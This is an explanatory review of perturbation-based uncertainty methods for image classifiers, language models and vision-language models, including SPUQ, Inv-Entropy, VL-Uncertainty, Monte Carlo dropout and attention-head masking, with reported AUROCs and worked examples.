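In other settings, augmentation reduces accuracy overall. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested it with four models on three sets of medical images. With 50 copies, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. ResNet-18 dropped from 87.0% to 55.4% on images of colon tissue. The only gain was ResNet-18's rise from 74.2% to 75.8% on skin lesions. More copies repaired only part of the loss, so the problem was a consistent bias, not random variation between copies.

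Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages from training. The networks had trained on unaltered images, so these averages didn't fit the altered ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a simple linear model without batch normalisation also lost 7.7 points on images of blood cells. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and rotating such a small image by up to 15 degrees changes a large share of its pixels. Wang and colleagues used larger scans and saw gains even for networks trained without augmentation. Medeiros's results therefore don't carry over to medical imaging in general, but they show that an operator should test augmentation on labelled data before trusting it. If rotation changes a network's answer on most familiar images, the network will raise too many false alarms to be useful.

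One way to keep the copies realistic is to learn how real images vary. *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The method adds noise to the compressed version so that the rebuilt copies vary in ways typical of the training data. It then trains the original network to reproduce the combined output for all the copies, so later predictions take less computation. This approach could miss some errors, because an autoencoder that has learned only familiar images may rebuild a strange one as something more ordinary, removing the feature that should have signaled uncertainty.

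### Does perturbation add anything to confidence?

Kalita and Singh tested this by applying six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of altered copies that keep the label with the average change in confidence. Their largest comparison covered four networks on four datasets. In each network, they kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer.

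| Score | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.876 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 |
| Share of copies that keep the label | 0.700 |

The consistency score was worse than ordinary confidence in all 16 combinations and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share of copies that kept the label separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.508, which is no better than guessing. The combined score reached 0.692, below the 0.773 of the logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits.

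They also proved why label changes tend to repeat what the margin already contains. For a label to change, a rival's logit must gain enough on the winning one to close the gap between them. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in all the logits, this requires

$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

An image with logits 10, 4 and 1 has a margin of 6, so its label can change only if the logits change by $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ of at least 4.24, as when the top logit falls by 3 and the second rises by 3. Consistency can add information only if the logits change more for wrong answers than for right answers with the same output, which is the condition on $\sigma$ from the start of the section. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images by margin. Within the groups, the size of the change separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.515, so mild perturbations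 did not meet the condition on ordinary images.

The inequality can identify images that don't need perturbed copies. The researchers measured $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$ on a separate set of unlabelled images and chose a cut-off that about 95% of them stayed below. A new image passes the test if its margin is above the cut-off, and at most 5% of new images can pass and still change their label. About 23% of images passed, and 98.9% of those had the right label, compared with 82.6% of the rest. But the test uses only the margin, so it is a confidence threshold, and its guarantee covers the label's stability but not its correctness.

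Averaging a network's confidence over perturbed copies of an image worked better than measuring how much its predictions for those copies differed. For 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence from a single prediction. For 13 other networks with newly trained last layers, both methods scored 0.865.

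Perturbation was more useful when the confidence itself had become unreliable. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Consistency under slight blurring detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. To use this, an operator needs to know what kind of damage to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a detector on confidence and consistency together. Including consistency raised the detector's AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the training data included labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.009 when all the training images were clean.

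Deliberate attacks are the other exception. An attacker can make the network very confident in a wrong label by changing pixels too slightly to notice. Consistency distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attacked images had higher confidence. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade the detector almost completely, but the attack succeeded in only 6% of cases, down from 98%.

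The errors that were hardest to detect in the study occurred without noise or attacks. On retinal scans, the networks with fixed earlier layers were right only 57% to 66% of the time, yet more than 90% of the perturbed copies kept their label. ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), one of the four classes, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans, which biased the networks against predicting it. Correcting the logits for this difference raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. The correction used the frequency of each class in the test set, which can't be determined by rotating or blurring a single scan.

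## How is a question perturbed for a language model?

Any picture can be rotated by two degrees, but text has no equally simple change. Changing a single letter can produce a different word, yet a question can keep its meaning even when every word is changed. Most methods therefore have a language model reword the question and rely on it to preserve the meaning. An image network normally gives the same output for the same picture, so resampling it reveals nothing, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Perturbing the question is therefore worth the extra computation only if it finds errors that resampling misses.

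### SPUQ

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, proposed the method that later researchers commonly use as a reference point. The name stands for sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification. It changes the prompt, the sampling temperature or both. The sampling temperature divides the logits, as in temperature scaling, so a higher one makes unlikely tokens more common. The method has four steps:

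1. Start from the original question $x_0$ and temperature $T_0$.
2. Create $k$ changed versions of them.
3. Run the model once on the original and once on each changed version, which gives the answers $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k$.
4. Measure how well the other answers agree with $y_0$, and use the result as the confidence in $y_0$.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of change to the prompt:

- **Rephrasing.** A single request to ChatGPT produces all $k$ rewordings.
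- **Dummy tokens.** The method adds characters with almost no meaning before or after the question, such as a line break, a tab, an ellipsis or extra question marks.
- **System messages.** Chat models receive a general instruction before the user's question, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The method replaces it with a similar one or an empty one.

For the temperature, they tried both random values and a fixed increase. Only the increase improved calibration.

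The confidence is a weighted average of the agreement between answers:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = s(x_0, x_i)$$

Here $s$ measures the similarity of two texts. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the changed prompt and the original, so a poor rewording counts for less. For yes-or-no questions, $s(y_0,y_i)$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For longer answers, the best of three similarity measures was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

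GPT-3's answers to one question show how perturbing a question can catch a confident error. The question was whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is about 17 years older, so the right answer is "Yes".

| Wording | Answer | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 92% |
| Begins "Is it likely that" | Yes | 83% |
| "Hit the age" instead of "reach the age" | No | 97% |
| Kendrick Lamar comes first in the sentence | Yes | 94% |
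| Begins "Is it possible that" | No | 95% |

Resampling the original question would mostly have returned "No", giving a confidence close to 1. Only two of the four rewordings produced the same answer, so with equal weights the confidence is $c = 2/4 = 0.50$. With made-up weights of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in the order of the table, it would be $(0.9 + 0.7)/3.0 \approx 0.53$.

Gao and colleagues also tested combining the answers by averaging the confidence in each one. In this example, the average likelihood is still 92%, because GPT-3 was about as confident in "Yes" as in "No". One has to compare the answers to see the error. A few rewordings can also miss it by chance. If each had an even chance of changing the answer, all four would return "No" one time in 16.

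Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ with GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2 on four sets of questions. SPUQ reduced the ECE by about half on average compared with the baselines, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and the questions. For summaries of news articles, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.406 with plain resampling to 0.209 with SPUQ. Results improved with more changed versions, but levelled off at about five. Rephrasing was the best of the three prompt changes in more than half of the tests.

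The lower ECE is weaker evidence of error detection than it may seem. These models were overconfident, so almost anything that lowers their confidence brings it closer to their accuracy. A higher sampling temperature lowers confidence by making all answers more varied, including correct ones. Gao and colleagues chose the temperature increase and the other settings by their ECE on 30 labelled questions, but for plain resampling they tuned only the similarity measure. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with rewording. They also report that SPUQ's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than the baselines' did in most tests, which is better evidence of error detection, but they give no AUROC. The models are also several generations old, and a current model may be much less sensitive to wording than GPT-3 was.

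### Rewording with the same number of answers

Keeping the number of answers fixed gives a more direct test of the effect of rewording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared six answers to a single wording with one answer to each of six wordings, and also tried mixtures, such as three answers to each of two wordings. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries. They report that spreading the answers over different wordings improved uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. They describe the gain as better calibration but measure it by AUROC, so it is a gain in discrimination.

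To find out how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording, Cox and colleagues represent each answer $Y$ as a vector and split its variance. For a single number, the split is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\text{Var}(Y \mid w)]}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w])}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

where $w$ is a random wording of the question. For vectors, they add up the variances over all dimensions.

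Suppose a question has two wordings and two possible answers, coded as 0 and 1. If one wording always produces 0 and the other always produces 1, the variance within wordings is 0 and the variance between them is 0.25. Resampling either wording alone would show no uncertainty, but comparing the two reveals the disagreement. If both wordings produce each answer half of the time, the variance within wordings is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0, so resampling a single wording is enough to show the uncertainty.

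Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that a model's confidence can also vary substantially between wordings of a question. They use conformal prediction, which returns a set of answer options instead of a single answer. The method guarantees that the set contains the right option with a chosen probability, as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones used to set it up. Smaller sets are more useful, but when a model's confidence varies with the wording, the sets have to be larger to keep the guarantee.

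Their method averages scores over several rewordings and trains a small additional network to estimate each option's probability from the language model's internal values. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the resulting sets were up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities. Most of the reduction came from the additional network. Rewording mainly made the sets more stable across different phrasings of the question. SPUQ also changes several things at once, so it would be a mistake to credit its whole improvement to rewording.

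### Why equivalent inputs carry information

As the previous section showed, adding small random noise to an input measures the length of the network's gradient, which can be a poor guide to error. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) limits the noise to changes that should not affect the answer.

They treat the input as a point $x$ in a space with many dimensions. Let $f^*(x)$ be the right answer, expressed as a number, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the model's answer. Nobody needs to know $f^*$ to know that some changes leave it the same, just as one can reword a question without knowing the answer. Close to a given input $x_0$, these are the steps at right angles to the gradient $\nabla f^*(x_0)$. The proof follows such a step:

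1. Draw a random step $z$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
2. Remove the part of $z$ that points along $\nabla f^*(x_0)$. To first order, the remaining step $z_\perp$ leaves the right answer unchanged.
3. Take the step. The model's answer changes by $\nabla \hat{f}(x_0) \cdot z_\perp$, plus a remainder that is negligible for small steps.
4. Only the part of the model's gradient at right angles to $\nabla f^*(x_0)$ contributes to this change. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, that part has length $\lVert \nabla \hat{f}(x_0) \rVert \sin\theta$.

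The variance of the model's answer over these equivalent inputs $x'$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Var}[\hat{f}(x')] = \lVert \nabla \hat{f}(x_0) \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta + O(\sigma)$$

The lemma requires both gradients to be non-zero at $x_0$, and $\hat{f}$ to have bounded first and second derivatives.

Suppose the input has two features and the right answer depends only on the first, so that $\nabla f^* = (1, 0)$. A model with the gradient $(3, 4)$ responds to both. Its gradient has length 5 and $\sin^2\theta = 16/25$, so the variance is $25 \times (16/25) \times \sigma^2 = 16\sigma^2$, all of it from the second feature. A model with the gradient $(3, 0)$ has zero variance, even if its answers to the perturbed inputs are all wrong by the same amount.

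The variance depends on the length of the model's gradient as well as on the angle. A model with the gradient $(6, 8)$ is misaligned by the same angle but has four times the variance, so the variance alone doesn't determine the degree of misalignment. The lemma also assumes that inputs change continuously and that answers are single numbers, neither of which is true of language. Song and colleagues therefore use the lemma to justify perturbing questions and develop a separate measure for text.

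### Inv-Entropy

The name is short for inverse entropy. Instead of asking how varied the answers to a question are, the measure asks how varied the questions behind an answer are. Song and colleagues argue that this is more stable to estimate, because very different questions often produce similar answers. The calculation works as follows:

1. Write nine rewordings of the question. Together with the original, this makes ten questions $x_i$.
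2. Have the model answer each of them five times, because a single answer would not show how much the answers to one wording vary.
3. Pick one of the five answers to each question at random and call it $y_i$.
4. Measure the similarity $a$ of every pair of questions, and divide each row of the resulting matrix by its sum:

$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{a(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i, x_k)}$$

5. Do the same with the answers to get a second matrix, $P_y$.
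6. Multiply the matrices, take the diagonal entries $p_i = (P_y P_x)[i,i]$, and compute $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.
7. Repeat the random choice of answers 30 times and average the values of $H$.

One can think of $p_i$ as the probability that a random walk starting at answer $i$ ends at question $i$. The walk jumps to an answer that is probably similar, moves to the question that produced it, and then jumps to a similar question. The diagonal entries don't generally add up to 1, so $H$ is not an entropy in the strict sense.

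A simple case makes the formula easier to follow. Suppose all ten questions are equally similar to one another, and any two answers are either identical, with similarity 1, or unrelated, with similarity 0. The formula then gives these values of $H$:

| Similarity between questions | All answers identical | Two groups of five | All answers different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
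| 0.8 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.42 | 3.10 |

More varied answers raise the uncertainty, but only if the questions also differ. In the top row, the questions are identical and the result is the same whatever the answers are, so Inv-Entropy cannot work with resampling alone. More varied questions produce a larger difference in uncertainty between consistent and inconsistent answers.

Song and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm to create more varied questions. It finds the key words in the original question and creates variants by deleting one of them or replacing it with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term. In each generation, it selects variants at random, favoring those close to the original. It then swaps the endings of pairs of variants and replaces or deletes more words. The final set mixes early and late generations, so it contains both mild and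 strong changes. These variants gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's rewordings on all three datasets where both were tested, for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The main comparison uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT's rewordings, without the genetic search. The datasets cover trivia, school science, Google queries, academic multiple-choice questions and arithmetic word problems. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

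| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other baseline | Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.788 |
| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.703 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.695 |

Inv-Entropy scored higher than semantic entropy, the spread of resampled answers over different meanings, on all five datasets, and much higher on TriviaQA and MMLU. But each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and except on MMLU, Inv-Entropy's lead over the best other baseline was about that size or smaller. The MMLU result also depends heavily on the similarity measure, and with a different one Inv-Entropy's AUROC was only 0.634.

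The sampling temperature explains part of the gap on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.579 at a temperature of 0.3, where a model tends to repeat itself and resampling has little variation to measure, to 0.732 at 1.4. Over the same range, a version of Inv-Entropy with another similarity measure fell from 0.870 to 0.810, so its lead shrank from 0.29 to 0.08. A comparison at low temperature therefore greatly exaggerates the benefit of rewording. Inv-Entropy also needs 50 answers per question in its standard form, although the version with one answer per wording performed reasonably well with ten.

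### A test that needs no right answers

Song and colleagues also propose a test that, unlike AUROC, doesn't require graded answers. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random, so they expect a good measure to give higher uncertainty. Their score, the temperature sensitivity of uncertainty, is the share of questions for which measured uncertainty rises with each increase in temperature across a series of temperatures.

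When the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 1.4, Inv-Entropy increased for 93% of the TriviaQA questions, but semantic entropy increased for only 26%. Inv-Entropy increased at every step from 0.3 to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 for 19% of the questions, and semantic entropy for 4%. Four values in random order would increase at every step one time in 24, or about 4%. On arithmetic problems, one of the baselines did better than Inv-Entropy, increasing at every step for 37% of the problems compared with 31%.

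This test rewards measures more for making fine distinctions than for warning accurately of errors. If a model names the right capital of France at every temperature, semantic entropy sensibly stays at 0, but the test counts this as a failure because uncertainty didn't rise. A measure that responds to small differences in wording would pass more easily, even if those differences had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. The test can show that a measure responds to randomness, but AUROC is much more relevant to finding confident errors.

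### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Answers can also differ because the question is unclear. "Who is the president of this country?" has many right answers until someone names the country. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) have a language model write several clarifications $C$, such as one that names the United States, and add each to the question $X$. The uncertainty about the answer $Y$ then splits into two parts, as it did for augmented images:

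$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid X, C)]}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

If a model confidently names a different president for each of two countries, the ambiguity is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the ignorance is 0. If the question already names the country but the model gives two people equal probability, the ambiguity is 0 and the ignorance is $\ln 2$. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, the ambiguity term separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications it reached 0.898, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right clarifications. To detect wrong answers, Hou and colleagues used rewordings instead and measured the total uncertainty. Their AUROC was 0.723 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy,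 but the gain on arithmetic problems was only from 0.882 to 0.897.

Cox and colleagues split uncertainty in the same kind of way as Hou and colleagues but attach the opposite labels. They call disagreement between wordings epistemic, while Hou and colleagues call disagreement between clarifications aleatoric. Both choices make sense, because rewordings of a clear question have the same right answer, while clarifications of an ambiguous question may have different ones.

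Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance without writing clarifications. It inserts one of the model's candidate answers into the prompt and asks the question again. Unlike rewording, this adds a suggestion that may be false. If a question has several valid answers and the model has learned them, inserting one should not change the probabilities much. A model that has not learned the answer is more likely to copy the inserted one. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. If the probabilities remain equal whichever answer is inserted, the mutual information between the inserted answer and the new one is 0, and the uncertainty looks like ambiguity. If the model repeats the inserted answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$, which points to ignorance.

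### Changing an image and a question together

A vision-language model receives a picture along with a question about it, so one can perturb either or both. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, do both at once:

1. Blur the picture to five different degrees.
2. Have a small language model reword the question five times at increasing temperatures, so that later versions tend to differ more from the original.
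3. Pair the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest of each.
4. Collect one answer to each pair and compute the semantic entropy of the five answers.
5. Flag the model's original answer as wrong if the entropy exceeds 1.

With natural logarithms, five answers that split into groups of 3, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.95 and pass, while groups of 2, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.05 and trigger the flag. The method therefore withholds an answer only if fewer than three of the five answers agree.

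Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten models and four sets of questions. It was better than semantic entropy at telling right answers from wrong ones in all 40 combinations of model and question set, though the gain ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points. On 218 questions about images, semantic entropy correctly classified 72.5% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Rewording the questions alone raised this to 74.3%, blurring the images alone to 77.1%, and doing both to 82.1%.

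The 82.1% is probably too optimistic, because each standard setting was the best of those the researchers tried on the same 218 questions. They varied the amount of blur, the rewording temperatures and the model that did the rewording, and most alternatives gave between 73% and 78%. Classification accuracy is also harder to interpret than AUROC, because a detector that labels every answer correct is as accurate as the model it checks.

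*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extends the approach to video, sound and point clouds, which represent three-dimensional objects as sets of points. It reports AUROCs instead. These were higher than those of semantic entropy on all 12 datasets in the main comparison, but many were still low. On the three video datasets, they were 0.554, 0.524 and 0.674. The highest was 0.777, on a set of sound recordings. GPT-4o's errors on questions about images were also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.561 compared with 0.528 for semantic entropy.

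Changing both the question and the video worked better than changing only one. On one of the video datasets, the AUROC was 0.516 without any perturbation, 0.530 with reworded questions, 0.541 with altered videos, and 0.554 with both, which is still only slightly better than guessing. The best result came from pairing mild changes with mild ones and using five samples. Random pairing reduced the AUROC to 0.511, and using ten samples reduced it to 0.549.

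### What happens when the meaning changes

As with image classifiers, disagreement indicates an error only if the perturbed inputs have the same right answer. Suppose the question is which hand is holding a cup in a photograph. If the method mirrors two of five copies, a model that sees perfectly will answer "left" three times and "right" twice. The entropy is 0.67, although every answer is correct for the picture the model received. The mirroring causes this uncertainty, which leads to false alarms.

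Whether a change preserves the meaning depends on the question as well as the picture. Mirroring a photograph is harmless if the question asks what animal it shows. Cropping is harmless only if it keeps everything the question refers to. The developer of an image classifier can choose suitable changes once, because the classifier always answers the same question, but users of a vision-language model can ask anything.

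Zhang and colleagues compared 12 changes to the image in *VL-Uncertainty*, using LLaVA-1.5 and the same 218 questions:

| Changes that can alter the meaning | Accuracy | Changes that preserve it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 72.0% | Blurring | 82.1% |
| Flipping | 71.6% | Sharpening | 74.3% |
| Rotating | 70.2% | Random noise | 73.9% |
| Cropping | 67.4% | Blackening random pixels | 73.9% |
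| Erasing a square | 64.7% | Changing brightness | 72.9% |
| | | Blackening or whitening pixels | 72.0% |
| | | Changing contrast | 71.6% |

The changes that preserve meaning did better on average, even with blurring excluded (73.1% compared with 69.2%). But changing the contrast was no better than flipping the picture. The score for blurring matches the full method's score, which suggests that the researchers also reworded the questions in these tests. If so, blurring was the only change that improved on rewording alone, which had reached 74.3%. Preserving the meaning prevents false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that a change will reveal the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-o* found a similar average advantage for such changes to video, sound and point clouds. Changing a video's speed, for example, worked better than cropping its frames.

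Rewording can fail in the same way. With LLaVA-1.5, detection accuracy was 82.1% when a language model with 3 billion parameters reworded the questions, but only 50.9% when the model had 0.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues explain that small models were poor at preserving the meaning of complex questions. Accuracy was also lower with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 73.4%, which they attribute to that model's tendency to add unnecessary details.

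A bad rewording distorts the estimate most when a method uses the worst result. Suppose three wordings give the right option probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If uncertainty is one minus the probability, the average is 0.33 and the worst is 0.7, but the 0.7 may reflect only a badly written question. Xin and colleagues compare the average, the worst result and a weighted average that favors wordings close to the original. SPUQ's weights have the same purpose, but they can't distinguish a faithful rewording in very different words from an unfaithful one that changes a single word.

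The results of the genetic search in Inv-Entropy cast doubt on the strict view that every variant must preserve the question's meaning. In one example, the original question is about a golfer who won both the British and US Opens in 1982. Some variants ask about a "driver" or a "medalist", and one replaces "championships" with "high_status". Song and colleagues obtained higher AUROCs with such different or garbled questions than with careful rewordings. This may be because a model that knows the answer can still recognise the golfer from the tournaments and the year, while a model that is guessing changes its answer more easily. If so, damaged questions can be useful as long as they keep enough clues to identify the right answer, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of having more varied questions.

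## What do perturbations inside the network add?

Rewording a question can change its right answer, the distance between the two versions is hard to measure, and a second language model usually has to write the new one. Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving the question alone and changing the network's weights or the values it computes internally. The right answer then stays the same, and the researchers choose the size of the change. They need access to those weights or values, and they have to keep the change small, because a large one damages the network and makes its answers vary even on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

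### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network processes the same input many times, with different values set to zero each time, and the spread of its outputs measures the uncertainty. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution of plausible weights instead of a single best set. Each pass amounts to a draw from that distribution.

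Suppose an ordinary pass gives the label "cat" a lead of 5 over the only other label, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993. Four passes with dropout give leads of 12, 8, 3 and −3. These also average 5, but the four probabilities of "cat" are 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.05, which average 0.75. The ordinary pass doesn't show that slightly different networks would label this picture differently.

Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had them extrapolate. Far from the data, the predictions made no sense with or without dropout, but repeated passes with dropout did show high uncertainty. However, Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, found that dropout assigns low uncertainty to some images unlike the training data, and suggested combining several dropout networks to address this.

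### Mutual information

Mutual information (MI) can also measure disagreement between the passes, as it does between augmented copies of an image. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used this quantity to choose which examples a person should label next, namely those on which plausible settings of the parameters disagree most. With two subnetworks and two labels, it works out as follows:

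| Probability of "cat" in each subnetwork | Entropy of average | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both of the first two rows, so its entropy is the same for confident disagreement and shared doubt. Shared doubt is typical of an ambiguous input, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. In the last row, both subnetworks confidently predict the same label, so MI is zero even if the label is wrong.

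Smith and Gal point out that MI cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If the average confidence stays at 0.99 under perturbation, MI is at most 0.056. A confident error therefore shows up in MI only if the perturbation lowers the average confidence.

Whether it does so may depend on where in the network the perturbation acts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied the very end of a language model, where it turns its last hidden state (a long vector of numbers) into logits. They calculated how far this vector can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. If token $i$ has probability $o_i$ and output vector $w_i$, and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, the limit is approximately

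$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2}}$$

They argue that a high probability can hide an unstable internal state. But with only two tokens, the square root equals $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert$, which contains the same factor $p(1-p)$ that made small pixel noise give mostly the same information as the confidence. Perturbing an earlier layer can add more new information, because the change then passes through much of the computation that produced the answer.

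### Masking attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Researchers have removed a large share of the heads with little loss in performance, but some behaviours depend on a single head.

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, use this redundancy to test answers. If several heads carry the information behind an answer, removing a few at random should not change it. If the answer depends on one head, it will change whenever that head is missing. Their method is called ASMI, for attention-subnetwork mutual information:

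1. The model writes one answer, always choosing the most probable token.
2. At a layer about 60% of the way through the model, the method switches off each of the 32 heads with a probability of 15%.
3. The model recomputes its probabilities for every token of the same answer.
4. The method repeats this with 40 random masks and computes the MI of the 40 predictions at each token.
5. It discounts disagreement between similar tokens and averages the result over the answer.

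The layers below the masked one give the same values every time, so the model computes them only once. Most current language models are trained without dropout, so the Bayesian justification doesn't directly apply to them. Kim and colleagues treat MI simply as a measure of disagreement.

They chose 40 masks and a 15% rate by calculation. With these settings, the chance that at least one head is never switched off is at most $32 \times 0.85^{40} \approx 0.048$. About 95% of the masks switch off at most eight heads, a quarter of the layer. Earlier studies suggest that models deteriorate sharply when they lose more than that.

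The semantic discount has the same purpose as grouping answers by meaning. One subnetwork may prefer "sleep" and another "sleeping", which is no reason for doubt. For each pair of masks, the method calculates how similar their likely next tokens are on average, using the model's own output vectors. If $A_t$ is the average over all pairs, the score for token $t$ is

$$u_t = \text{MI}_t\,(1 - A_t)$$

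Suppose two subnetworks each assign probability 1 to a different token, so MI is 0.693. If the tokens have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.14. If the similarity is 0.2, as it might be for "garden" and "bedroom", the score is 0.55.

### Confident but fragile answers

Kim and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had gone through post-training. The questions came from three grounded datasets, in which the answer depends on a supplied text, and from TriviaQA without any text. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for one that rejects the worst answers first. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer and requires no extra computation. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

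| Dataset | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy, 10 samples | ASMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| SQuAD (encyclopedia passages) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| BabiQA (short artificial stories) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Across the four models, ASMI matched or beat semantic entropy in ten of the 12 grounded combinations, although it needs only one answer. It took 27% less time than semantic entropy on CoQA but 15% more on the shorter SQuAD texts.

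A score that ranks answers well could still be measuring confidence indirectly, as the image score largely was. To check this, the researchers predicted each ASMI score from the answer's sequence probability and entropy, then tested whether the unexplained remainder could detect errors. With the two Qwen models, the remainder had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.60 in five of six grounded combinations, though one of those five fell to 0.501 with new random masks. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.495 and 0.511, about chance. Masking therefore adds a little information on grounded questions. Kalita and Singh's comparable figure for slightly altered images was 0.515.

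This small amount of information can matter a lot to an operator who acts only on confident answers. The researchers took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest sequence probability and withheld the more fragile half of those, leaving a quarter of all answers. The last column shows the result of withholding the same number of answers based on entropy instead.

| Dataset | Retained error, confident half | After filtering by ASMI | After filtering by entropy |
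|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On the grounded questions, ASMI roughly halved the retained error. Coverage also fell by half, so any sensible filter would have achieved some of that reduction, as entropy did. The tests used 1,000 questions from each grounded dataset, so the last quarter retained was about 250 answers. Among these, ASMI left only nine fewer errors than entropy on each dataset, with 14 versus 23 on BabiQA and 18 versus 27 on CoQA.

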